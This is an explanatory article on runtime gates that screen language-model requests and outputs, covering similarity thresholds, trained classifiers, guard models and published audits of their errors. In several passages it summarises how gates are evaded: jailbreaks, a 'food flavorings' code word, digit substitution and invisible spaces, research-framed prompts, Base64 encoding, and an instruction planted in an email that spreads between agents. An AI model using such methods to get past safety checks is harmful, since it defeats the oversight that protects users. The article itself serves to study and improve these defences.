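# Runtime Ethical Gating of Language-Model Outputs: How Responses Are Paused, Discarded and Replaced

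## What an output gate is and where it sits

An output gate is software around a language model that controls whether the model's answer reaches the user. Companies and public bodies that run chatbots use gates to withhold answers such as those that would help someone make a weapon or that reveal another person's private details. Vendors mostly sell them as "guardrails". A gate scores a text and acts on the score. It does not alter the model, and it usually writes nothing itself apart from a stock message or two.

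*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built at Intel in about 200 lines of Python. When an office worker types, "How do I kill a process that has frozen?", the question goes to the gate first. Pattern-matching rules search it for ten categories of harm, for the stock phrases of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model to break its own rules), and for harmless phrases that only look violent, such as "kill a process". The matches determine a risk score from 0 to 4. A harmless phrase of this kind lowers the score unless the rules have also found a jailbreak, so the worker's question scores low.

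The model then drafts an answer that tells the worker to look up the process number and type a command. This draft is a candidate response until the gate releases it. The gate replaces the draft only if the risk score has reached a set level and the draft gives a procedure (numbered steps, code, quantities). This draft consists of steps and code, but its risk score is low, so the worker gets the answer. If the question had been how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the rules had flagged it, a draft with numbered steps would have met both conditions. The user would have seen only a short refusal with a safe alternative.

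Khan and colleagues score the request and check only the form of the draft, whereas commercial gates usually judge the content of both. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Amazon's model-hosting service: the gate checks the request, and if it fails, the service discards the model's run and returns a blocked message. If the request passes, the gate also checks the response, then returns it unchanged, replaces it with a fixed message, or masks the sensitive details. The fixed messages can be very bare. According to IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, watsonx.ai users see "The input was rejected as inappropriate" or, in place of a blocked answer, "Potentially harmful text removed".

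### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a single number for how likely a text is to be of the forbidden kind, or how closely it resembles that kind. The 70% in a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is a score. A threshold is the score at which the action changes. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast reaches 40% has a threshold of 40%. They choose that threshold by weighing how much they mind getting wet against how much they mind carrying an umbrella, and the operator of a gate makes the same sort of choice.

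Some gates get their score from a classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Others compare the text with stored examples using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and related texts get similar lists. "My train was late" and "the 8:15 never turned up" share almost no words, but their lists should be similar, and both should be very different from the list for a pancake recipe. Search engines also use embeddings. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, stores government web pages as embeddings so that it can find those relevant to a question, as DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* explains.

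A gate built on embeddings computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and compares it with a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of such checks in software for AI agents, examined 11 suspected cases, confirmed nine, and recorded thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. Many of these checks had nothing to do with ethics. One popular tool uses 0.95 to decide whether a document is redundant, and another uses 0.8 to decide whether an answer is correct. Readers can therefore learn very little from a threshold of 0.8 unless they know which texts the gate compares and what it does with the result.

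A gate can block something acceptable, which is a false positive, or miss something it was meant to stop, which is a false negative. For example, Adobe offers programmers a sample filter that blocks any message containing the word "password". It would block a customer who writes "I forgot my password, where is the reset page?" but let through someone who writes "tell me the code your administrator logs in with". False positives are one source of over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests, though a model can over-refuse without any gate.

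Which error matters more depends on the setting. When the GOV.UK Chat team first added a check on its chatbot's answers, it singled out false positives as the error to watch, because they would restrict what the service could do. The team's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes missed cases as acceptable in a closed pilot. They would be harder to defend in a service open to the general public.

### Where the gate can stand

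The cheapest place for a gate is in front of the model. If a gate there blocks a request on Amazon's service, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a more ordinary use of this position, a routing step that classifies what the user wants and directs the query to a suitable kind of response. A gate in front of the model checks only the request, so it cannot catch a bad answer to an innocent question.

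A gate placed after the model checks the finished draft. The GOV.UK team added one after red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, exposed problems that the team did not think better prompts could fix. The gate was a second call to a language model, which checked the draft against rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what such a check should exclude. The team considered one call per rule but chose a single call with all the rules in one prompt, which was quicker and cheaper, and accepted the risk that a complicated prompt would fail.

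A check at this point makes the user wait, because the model has to finish the whole draft before the gate can assess it. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, but GOV.UK Chat did not. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users responded well to streaming, but that it would mean redesigning some of the safety checks.

Gates that work during generation are meant to avoid this problem. For two of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while it runs a separate check on the content. The system then either ends generation or resumes sending text.

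Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) also reads a model's internal numbers. It scores the request before the answer begins and can score the answer again at every token (a word or a piece of one). The operator chooses whether a score above the threshold triggers a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the answer elsewhere. The overhead is small, between 0.82% and 2.26% on a model with 122 billion parameters, because the model has already done most of the reading. A separate guard model, trained to judge whether a request or response breaks a policy, has to read everything again. Designs like PGuard are less clearly outside the model, but PGuard is still a gate because it leaves the model's weights and choice of words unchanged.

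A gate can also judge the request and the response together. Anthropic's first classifiers checked them separately, and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how attackers exploited this by getting the model to write about chemical reagents under the name of "food flavorings". Such an answer looks like cookery on its own, but is much easier to recognise alongside the request that set up the code. Anthropic replaced the two checks with one "exchange" classifier that evaluates the response in the context of the request. Its testers then found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The change increased computation by 50%. Anthropic reduced it again with a cascade, in which a check that uses little computation screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one.

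### What the gate does with the draft

A gate with a single threshold can only pass or block a response. Adding a second threshold creates an ambiguous band between the two, where the score is high enough to raise concern but not high enough to act on alone.

| Class | Score | Action | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Below the lower threshold | Release | The candidate response, unchanged |
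| Ambiguous | Between the thresholds | Hold for a second check | A delay, then the draft or something else |
| Prohibited | Above the upper threshold | Discard | None of the draft; perhaps a new attempt |
| Prohibited | Above the upper threshold | Replace | A refusal message, a masked version, or an answer from a fallback model |

Discarding and replacing usually go together, since a user who gets nothing will assume the service is broken. They are still separate decisions. An operator can discard a draft and have the model try again, or keep nearly all of it and redact one telephone number.

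Products divide up the actions differently. *ADR-085* (2026), the software company Netresearch's design record for an extension to the TYPO3 publishing system, defines five verdicts for its gate: allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny. "Require approval" is a hold that lasts until a person decides, and "retry" is a discard followed by a new draft. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists block and mask, along with a "detect" setting that releases everything and records what the gate found. That setting is useful for testing a gate on real traffic before letting it block or change responses.

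Two products that advertise guardrails may do quite different things. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that a deployment state whether it filters prompts, responses or both, which risk categories it has switched on, the score at which it blocks, and the refusal text or fallback it then uses. Without those details, an outsider cannot reproduce the gate's behaviour.

### The policy behind the score

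A written policy, not the score, defines what is prohibited. The policy may have little to do with danger. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) includes the example of a video-game forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating.

A policy affects a conventional classifier's score only indirectly. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to the policy, and the classifier learns from the labels. As OpenAI points out, the classifier is never given the policy. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the rules means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy and the text as separate inputs, so an operator can edit the rules and apply them immediately. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on cases where the same content gets different labels under different active rules. *PolicyShiftGuard*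 (2026) tested guard models on images and found that existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the policy when it changed.

A guard model's score depends on its policy, even when the model and the texts stay the same. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen team's guard model, which sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whom one asks. A strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode treats them as safe. The team measured both with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most of the unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. On Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.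 Neither mode was more accurate on both sets because the people who labelled them drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

The earliest gates were keyword filters, which are easy to evade. In tests on Khan and colleagues' pattern rules, replacing letters with digits or inserting an invisible space cut the share of attacks flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%. Trained moderation classifiers followed, including Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's 2022 Moderation API. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these covered only a fixed list of categories and were not built for long conversations. Guard models replaced the classifier with a language model, as in Meta's Llama Guard, which *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) dates to 2023.

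### Gates and trained refusal

A chatbot can also decline a request without a gate, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The model then writes the refusal itself. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, while a gate acts on the model's input or output without changing the parameters. A trained refusal and a gate's refusal can look identical to the user. The two methods are compatible, because a gate has nothing to stop when the draft already refuses.

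Most deployed systems use both refusal training and a gate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but that the models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. In tests Anthropic reported later, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no gate, compared with 4.4% when the first version of the gate was added. Training can also prevent some jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI still put classifiers around Astra, and warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

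A gate can be useful even where training works well. Most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it, as Khan and colleagues observe, but they can add a gate themselves. A gate can also apply different rules to different customers. OpenAI's gates for GPT-5.6 block some biology and cybersecurity help that the model's training alone would allow, but vetted researchers can apply for a looser setting.

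When a model is combined with system-level safeguards, it is harder to say how safe "the model" itself is. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content with those safeguards off, so that the results describe the model's own behaviour, and reports the performance of its monitors separately. Jailbreaks can still get past both layers. In every round of testing GPT-5.6 with its safeguards in place, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many different cybersecurity requests, often within hours. The testers had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on the classifiers' labels.

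## Scoring text by its similarity to stored examples

A gate can measure how similar each new text is to the examples on a list of texts it should block. This needs no training, and an operator can cover a new kind of request by adding a sentence or two to the list.

To set up such a gate, the operator writes the examples and runs each one through an embedding model. The gate stores the resulting embeddings. When a new text arrives, the same model produces its embedding, and the gate computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and every stored one. It then compares the highest similarity with a threshold. Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* describes a check of this type that can run on the request, the candidate response or both.

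For two embeddings u and v, the formula is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the lists' directions, so the result falls between −1 and 1, with 1 meaning that the lists point the same way.

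Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a gate stores two prohibited requests, one about picking a neighbour's lock, with the embedding (4, 3, 0), and one about copying a bank card, with the embedding (0, 3, 4). A user asks how to get into next door's house without a key, and the encoder turns this into (3, 4, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The dot product with the lock example is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, which gives a cosine of 0.96. The dot product with the bank-card example is 12, which gives 0.48. The higher score is 0.96, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 blocks the request.

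A gate can also compare the text with the average of a group of examples. The average of the two stored embeddings is (2, 3, 2), and its cosine with the user's request is about 0.87, so a gate with the same threshold of 0.9 would let the request through. Using an average requires only one comparison per group, and a single badly chosen example cannot trigger the gate on its own. But the average of an example about locks and one about bank cards lies between the two subjects, where there are few real requests. Averages work better for groups of similar examples.

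Some products add a list of approved examples. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a gateway called AISIX, describes a separate threshold for each list. The gateway blocks a text that scores high enough against any "deny" example, even if the text also matches an "allow" example. If the operator has supplied "allow" examples, the gateway also blocks a text that matches none of them. AISIX scores each of the user's messages separately, because one short harmful message would have little effect on the embedding of a long conversation.

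### How NeMo Guardrails uses similarity

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for building gates and scripted dialogues, uses similarity mainly to identify what a user wants. The developer writes sample messages and labels each with an intent. In NVIDIA's example, a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report, the developer has labelled "What was the movement on nonfarm payroll?" as a question about headline numbers.

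When someone asks how many people were unemployed in March, the toolkit finds the five sample messages closest to the question. It puts them in a prompt and has a language model name the intent, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*. The intent then triggers whatever the developer has scripted, such as an answer or a refusal. By default, similarity only selects the examples that the language model sees, and the process uses no threshold to decide the intent.

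Developers who want a faster system can have the toolkit determine the intent from embeddings alone. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists this mode as off by default, with no similarity threshold set. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, which documents an earlier version, explains the mode more fully and uses 0.75 as an example threshold. If the similarity score is below the threshold, the toolkit uses the language model to determine the intent, unless the developer has named a fixed fallback intent. The page recommends raising the threshold to 0.8 if there are false positives, and warns that suitable values depend on the model.

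NeMo ranks stored texts by cosine similarity but converts the cosine to an older kind of score before applying a threshold, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.embeddings.basic*. A threshold of 0.75 in NeMo therefore may not correspond to a cosine of 0.75, and a developer who copies the number into a gate that uses the raw cosine may end up with a much stricter or looser gate than expected.

### Two thresholds in practice

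CASCADE is a layered defence with two thresholds for applications that connect models to outside tools. It looks for prompt injection, meaning text that smuggles instructions into a model's input. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) presents the developers' later audit of each decision in their own tests, and openly reports what went wrong.

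CASCADE compares each text with a reference set of 565 texts, some harmless and some malicious, and derives a risk score between 0 and 1. It then combines this with the results of pattern-matching rules into a decision score, σ. The documented rule is:

- σ below 0.36: allow
- σ from 0.36 up to 0.49: send for review
- σ of 0.49 or more: block

The system passes a text that scores 0.30, holds one that scores 0.42 for a reviewer, and blocks one that scores 0.55. Both thresholds apply to the blended score σ, not to a cosine. A few extra rules can send a text to review whatever its score.

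The developers ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. With its optional language-model reviewer switched off, the system allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and sent the other 3,424 (68.5%) to review, far more than most organisations could pay people to read. Because so many texts were sent to review, the error rates depend heavily on whether a referral counts as a detection. If it does, CASCADE caught 94.77% of the malicious texts, with a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only a block counts, it caught 0.80%, with a false-positive rate of 1.51%.

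CASCADE's blocking rule hardly worked. It blocked only 24 texts, all among the first 48 that the system processed, because a calibration component supplied different thresholds during a warm-up period. The system's description had left this out. CASCADE blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but sent identical copies to review later.

The remaining 27 blocks came from a check for leaked credentials, not from similarity scoring. The check was meant for responses from outside tools but ran on the first 100 characters of the input. Words such as "password" triggered it, and 23 of the 27 blocked texts were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

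The released code contained four candidate values for the review threshold, but the logs suggest that 0.36 was in use. The similarity stage moves certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold in force, and the logs showed 158 texts at exactly 0.31 and 88 at 0.34. The logs did not include σ, so nobody can check the individual decisions against it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read a random sample of eight false positives and found that four were ordinary requests, including one for a company's customer-service number and one about repairing a cracked pipe. Three of the four had similarity-based scores of 0.51 or 0.52. The developers suspect that the comparison was responding to the form of short questions. They also found the scores of such false positives so tightly bunched that any threshold on that score that removed them would also miss many real attacks.

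The test set made CASCADE look better than it was. About two thirds of the texts were other texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a few lines imitating a tool call. CASCADE flagged 21.15% of harmless texts when they stood alone, but only 3.21% of the same texts inside the harmless wrapper. On distinct texts without wrappers, it caught 85.84% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21.13% of the harmless ones. Those figures may still be optimistic, because the team had developed the system on the same collection.

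### Training a classifier on embeddings

A gate that scores text by its closest stored example gives equal weight to everything in the embedding, including features unrelated to harm. A classifier trained on many labelled embeddings can learn which features matter. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a gate with such a classifier to screen requests before they reach a model.

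Reflex-Guard first looks for Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits that people sometimes use to hide a request, and decodes it. An encoder then turns the request into 384 numbers, and a classifier converts those into a probability that the request is harmful. The gate blocks at a probability of 0.25 or more. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers, the simplest of which was logistic regression:

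$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here x is the embedding, and training sets w (a list of 384 weights) and b (a single number). The calculation still takes a dot product with the embedding, but it uses the learned weights in place of a stored example. A raw score w·x + b of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a raw score of about −1.1 gives 0.25.

The data consisted of 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts. The team trained seven classifiers on 26,000 of them, split evenly between harmful and harmless. On held-out prompts, the best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, caught 95.9% of the harmful ones, and logistic regression caught 94.7%. The classifier most similar to a gate with a stored list was k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the five closest training examples. It caught only 86.0%, but the prompts it flagged were more likely to be harmful than those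 flagged by any other classifier.

The main advantage of this method is speed. The encoder took about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the fastest classifier added 2.3. The classifier with 95.9% recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) averaged about 70 milliseconds in the full pipeline. The paper's headline result pairs that recall with a latency of 37.6 milliseconds, which belongs to a different classifier. Even 70 milliseconds is well below the 255 that the paper cites for the guard model Llama Guard 2, but that figure comes from earlier work, not a test on the same hardware.

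With logistic regression, the default threshold produced a false-positive rate of 5.4%, so the gate would block about one harmless prompt in twenty.

Ahmed and colleagues also disguised harmful requests in three ways, and found that the disguises produced very different scores. They used the classifier with the highest recall:

| Disguise | Mean probability | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
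| A string of noise added to the request | 0.79 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Base64, after decoding | 0.63 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| A harmless-looking frame, such as research or teaching | 0.05 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The noise carries little meaning, so the harmful request still dominates the embedding. Base64 is a problem only if the system doesn't decode it before scoring, in which case the gate caught just 7% of prompts. A research or teaching frame is harder to catch because its ordinary, meaningful language pulls the embedding towards harmless requests. The gate caught all of these prompts at a threshold of 0.03, but missed a quarter at 0.04 and all of them at 0.25.

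Lowering the threshold to 0.03 for everyone is a possible fix, but it is unclear how many harmless prompts this would flag. Ahmed and colleagues report that it would flag none, since none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that about 5% of the prompts the same classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.25 were harmless, which means some harmless prompts scored at least 0.25. They also suggest using 0.03 only when a request contains phrases such as "for educational purposes", which would subject many students and teachers to the stricter check.

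### Similar wording, opposite meaning

Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while rewording it without changing its meaning canAlter nearly every word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the audit that found thresholds ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, compared word overlap in its own test sentences, where 1 means identical vocabulary. A typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for a faithful restatement. A similarity score that mostly follows the wording will therefore rate the reversal as the closer match.

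Scott Frias audited a "drift guard" from a deployed system for AI agents. The guard was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking rewrites Frias gave it. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the pair scored 0.9608.

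A higher threshold would not have fixed the guard, because the scores of bad and faithful rewrites overlapped. The 56 bad rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Frias measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of rewrite, for which guessing gives 0.5. Even a threshold chosen using the correct labels reached no more than 0.58. The guard did worst on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity or unit. It did better on plain negation, which is usually blamed for such failures.

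These results leave open whether encoders miss the meaning altogether or register it but respond more strongly to the wording. To find out, Frias built a set of sentence pairs in which wording and meaning vary independently. Each original sentence has variants of four kinds. If the original were "Withhold the study drug from participants with chest pain", they might look like this:

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
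|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Withhold the study drug from all participants with chest pain | Nobody whose chest hurts should get the trial medicine |
| Opposite instruction | Give the study drug to participants with chest pain | Keep the trial medicine going even if someone's chest hurts |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations on the full set of 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. He reported AUROC, the chance that a score correctly ranks two randomly chosen pairs, one from each group. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

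All nine configurations distinguished similar wording from different wording very well, with AUROCs of at least 0.975. When Frias held the wording constant and tested whether they could distinguish the same instruction from its opposite, their AUROCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The encoder in the deployed guard scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks in this test, roughly the same as chance.

The strongest encoders picked up meaning. With word overlap held equal, the best two separated complete reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. But when Frias tested the same encoders only on reversals in similar words and agreements in different words, as a careless tester might, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar than every agreement. The common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation may therefore come from badly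 designed tests.

A fixed threshold makes poor use of the information that the good encoders capture. The best threshold for pairs with similar wording differed from the best one for pairs with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, and a gate that uses only the cosine has no way to select the right one. Frias tested all nine configurations on both tasks with five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

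The rewrites that Frias gave the drift guard came in two sets, and a separate writing session produced the second. He tested three repairs on both:

- Replacing the guard's encoder with one of the strongest gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second.
- Adding word overlap as a second input, so that the gate could correct for it, gave 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second. Frias had fitted this correction on his 80 balanced pairs, and had predicted in advance that it would pass.
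- A model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

The second repair failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets of rewrites. The correction worked fairly well on the first set but was close to guessing on the second. A team that tested only on its own sentences would have deployed the gate believing it was fixed.

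The audit is small. Each cell of the design had ten pairs per task, one annotator supplied the labels, and a single model generated the sentences, mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end, which checked for drift in instructions rather than ethical problems.

Applying these results to an ethical gate requires inference. A drift guard approves texts with high scores, but a gate with a list of prohibited examples blocks them, so the same weakness would have different effects. Suppose the list includes "How do I get into my ex's phone without her knowing?" Someone who asks "How do I stop my ex getting into my phone without me knowing?" uses most of the same words and could be blocked. Someone who asks for an app that secretly forwards another person's messages uses very few of them and might get through. The CASCADE results also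 suggest that surface form can raise a score, but neither study measured how often an ethical gate makes these mistakes.

### Resemblance and permission

Even a perfect understanding of a text is sometimes not enough to decide whether to block it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a gate that tries to stop malicious instructions from spreading by email between AI agents. If an agent's reply closely resembles a message it has retrieved, the gate treats this as a sign that the agent is passing on an instruction. DonkeyRail measures overlapping words and phrases instead of comparing embeddings, so its error rates may not apply to a gate that uses cosine similarity.

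Xiao planted a harmless instruction in an old email, telling the agent to add seven to a ticket number, print the result, and include the procedure in its reply. The instruction counted as spreading if the next two agents in the chain both did the sum with new ticket numbers, so that they couldn't succeed by copying an earlier answer. It spread in 19 of 72 attempts with the model gpt-6-luna, and DonkeyRail missed eight of those 19. It never spread with another model, gpt-6.1-sol.

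The gate also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from gpt-6-luna. Nearly all the false positives occurred when the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template. The gate flagged every reply that correctly completed such a task, but none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. Xiao then raised the threshold until the gate flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. At that threshold, it still flagged 15 of the original legitimate replies, whose requests and source messages had different formats, and caught only one of the 19 spreading instructions.

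Better scoring might reduce these errors, but Xiao also describes a problem that no score based on the text alone can solve. When an assistant gives out a colleague's phone number, the request and reply may be identical in two cases, while company policy allows the disclosure in one and forbids it in the other. A gate that checks only the text must make the same decision in both cases, so it gets one wrong. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases with identical texts and opposite policies. A fixed answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a check that consulted the policy was right in all of them. The argument also applies to embeddings, trained classifiers and guard models, unless they also receive the policy and the facts it depends on.

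### Where similarity is enough

Similarity scoring works best when only the subject of a message matters. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* shows how to restrict a service to programming questions with four approved phrases, including "write code" and "debug this function", and a similarity threshold of 0.60. A coding assistant should accept requests to fix a bug and requests to explain one, so the guard does not have to distinguish between them. NeMo uses similarity in much the same way to match messages to intents, and after a mistake the user usually has to do no more than rephrase the question.

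Similarity scoring is also well suited to catching known jailbreak prompts. People copy these from one another, often with small changes, and a stored copy should catch many of the variants. Among malicious texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 92.41% of those that were also in its reference set and 83.18% of the rest. This is some evidence that storing examples helps, though the stored texts may have been easier to detect for other reasons.

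In either case, the operator has to find the threshold by looking at real scores. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* advises AISIX users to start in a mode that records scores without blocking anything, and to check the scores of texts that the gate allowed. If those scores fall just short of the threshold, the gate produces no alerts and can look as if it never ran. Frias suggests adding pairs of test sentences that share their wording but differ in meaning, preferably written by someone outside the team. None of the four software test suites he examined contained such pairs.

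Similarity alone should not determine the final decision when that decision depends on a word such as "not", on what the user intends to do with the answer, or on whether they have permission. A quick similarity check can still flag such messages for a slower check that evaluates the whole request against the relevant policy.

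## Scoring text with trained classifiers and language-model judges

Trained classifiers and language-model judges can often distinguish requests that a similarity check confuses. A classifier learns the difference from examples of both kinds, and a judge compares the request with a written policy.

### Turning a policy into a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) was the first full account of how to build a classifier from a written policy. Anthropic has since replaced the system it describes, but newer projects follow much the same steps.

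The developers began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to restrict and which to permit. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and producing banned chemicals. The permitted list includes household products, school chemistry and making a sandwich. It also includes creating a fake ID, because this classifier covered only chemical weapons.

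To create training examples, the developers then used a language model that had not been trained to refuse. It wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out any refusals. The developers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes preserve the meaning, so each new example keeps its label. The developers also added ordinary harmless material from contractors.

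Next, the developers trained one classifier for requests and another for responses, both starting from an existing language model. The request classifier receives the conversation followed by the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", and its prediction of the next word is the verdict. The response classifier produces a score after every token. Both worked better when they started from a model trained only to predict text than from a finished chatbot. The developers suspect that chatbot training makes a model classify a broader range of text as harmful, such as any discussion of explosives.

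Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

An improved version had a longer list of permitted subjects, more varied training data and new thresholds. This version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in the automated tests mentioned earlier. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

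The 3,000 hours of human testing in the paper's summary were spent on the prototype, while the 0.38-point refusal figure comes from the improved version, which the human testers did not attack. The low refusal figure also depends on a narrow policy. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader weapons policy, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Even the narrow version made far more mistakes on specialist chemistry questions.

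### Stating what to allow

Training a good classifier takes a list of permitted content as well as a list of harms. Anthropic tested this by removing the examples generated from the permitted list while keeping the general pool of harmless text. Including those examples improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. They help because the operator can tolerate only so many false positives. If a classifier gives high scores to homework questions, the operator has to raise the threshold to let them through, which also lets through some harmful requests.

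*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea much more widely. It describes two open request classifiers from the company Astroware AI. Their constitution covers 29 areas of harm and 17 of ordinary use. For each narrow type of harm, the developers listed the vocabulary it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most likely to be mistaken for it. Arson, for example, shares "accelerant" and "ignition point" with fire investigation. A policy that only prohibited help with arson would not specify whether a fire investigator's question about accelerants was acceptable.

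The developers gave every harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, history or clinical work. A classifier trained on both has to use the whole request, not just a word like "accelerant", to get the right answer.

These counterparts address what the developers call boundary false positives, where a classifier blocks a legitimate request because it resembles a prohibited one. Baseline false positives occur when a classifier blocks an everyday request for other reasons, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. To reduce these, the training data also includes general harmless requests about subjects such as cooking and programming. Of the 1.26 million training and test examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a prohibited subject, and 17% are everyday requests.

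The developers at first translated only the harmful examples into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the safe examples too reduced the problem but did not solve it. The smaller released model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still flagged 68.5% of safe requests in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones.

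That model did much better on seven public English test sets, with an average F1 of 90.9, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing guard, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 87.0. HaloGuard may have had an advantage because its training examples imitate text from the training portions of four of the seven sets. The scores also reflect the whole training method, so they don't measure how much the matched pairs contributed. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that permitted examples matter.

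Astroware's developers also reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors and concluded that many were labeling errors in the test sets. They rejected the official label for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false positives. Among the apparent misses was "Tell me a joke about men", which one test set labeled harmful. But the developers judged the labels against HaloGuard's own constitution, so some of these "mislabels" are disagreements about policy.

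### A label for disputed cases

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is meant for such disagreements. Few of the guard's 1.19 million training examples clearly fitted the label, so the Qwen team used disagreement between classifiers to find more.

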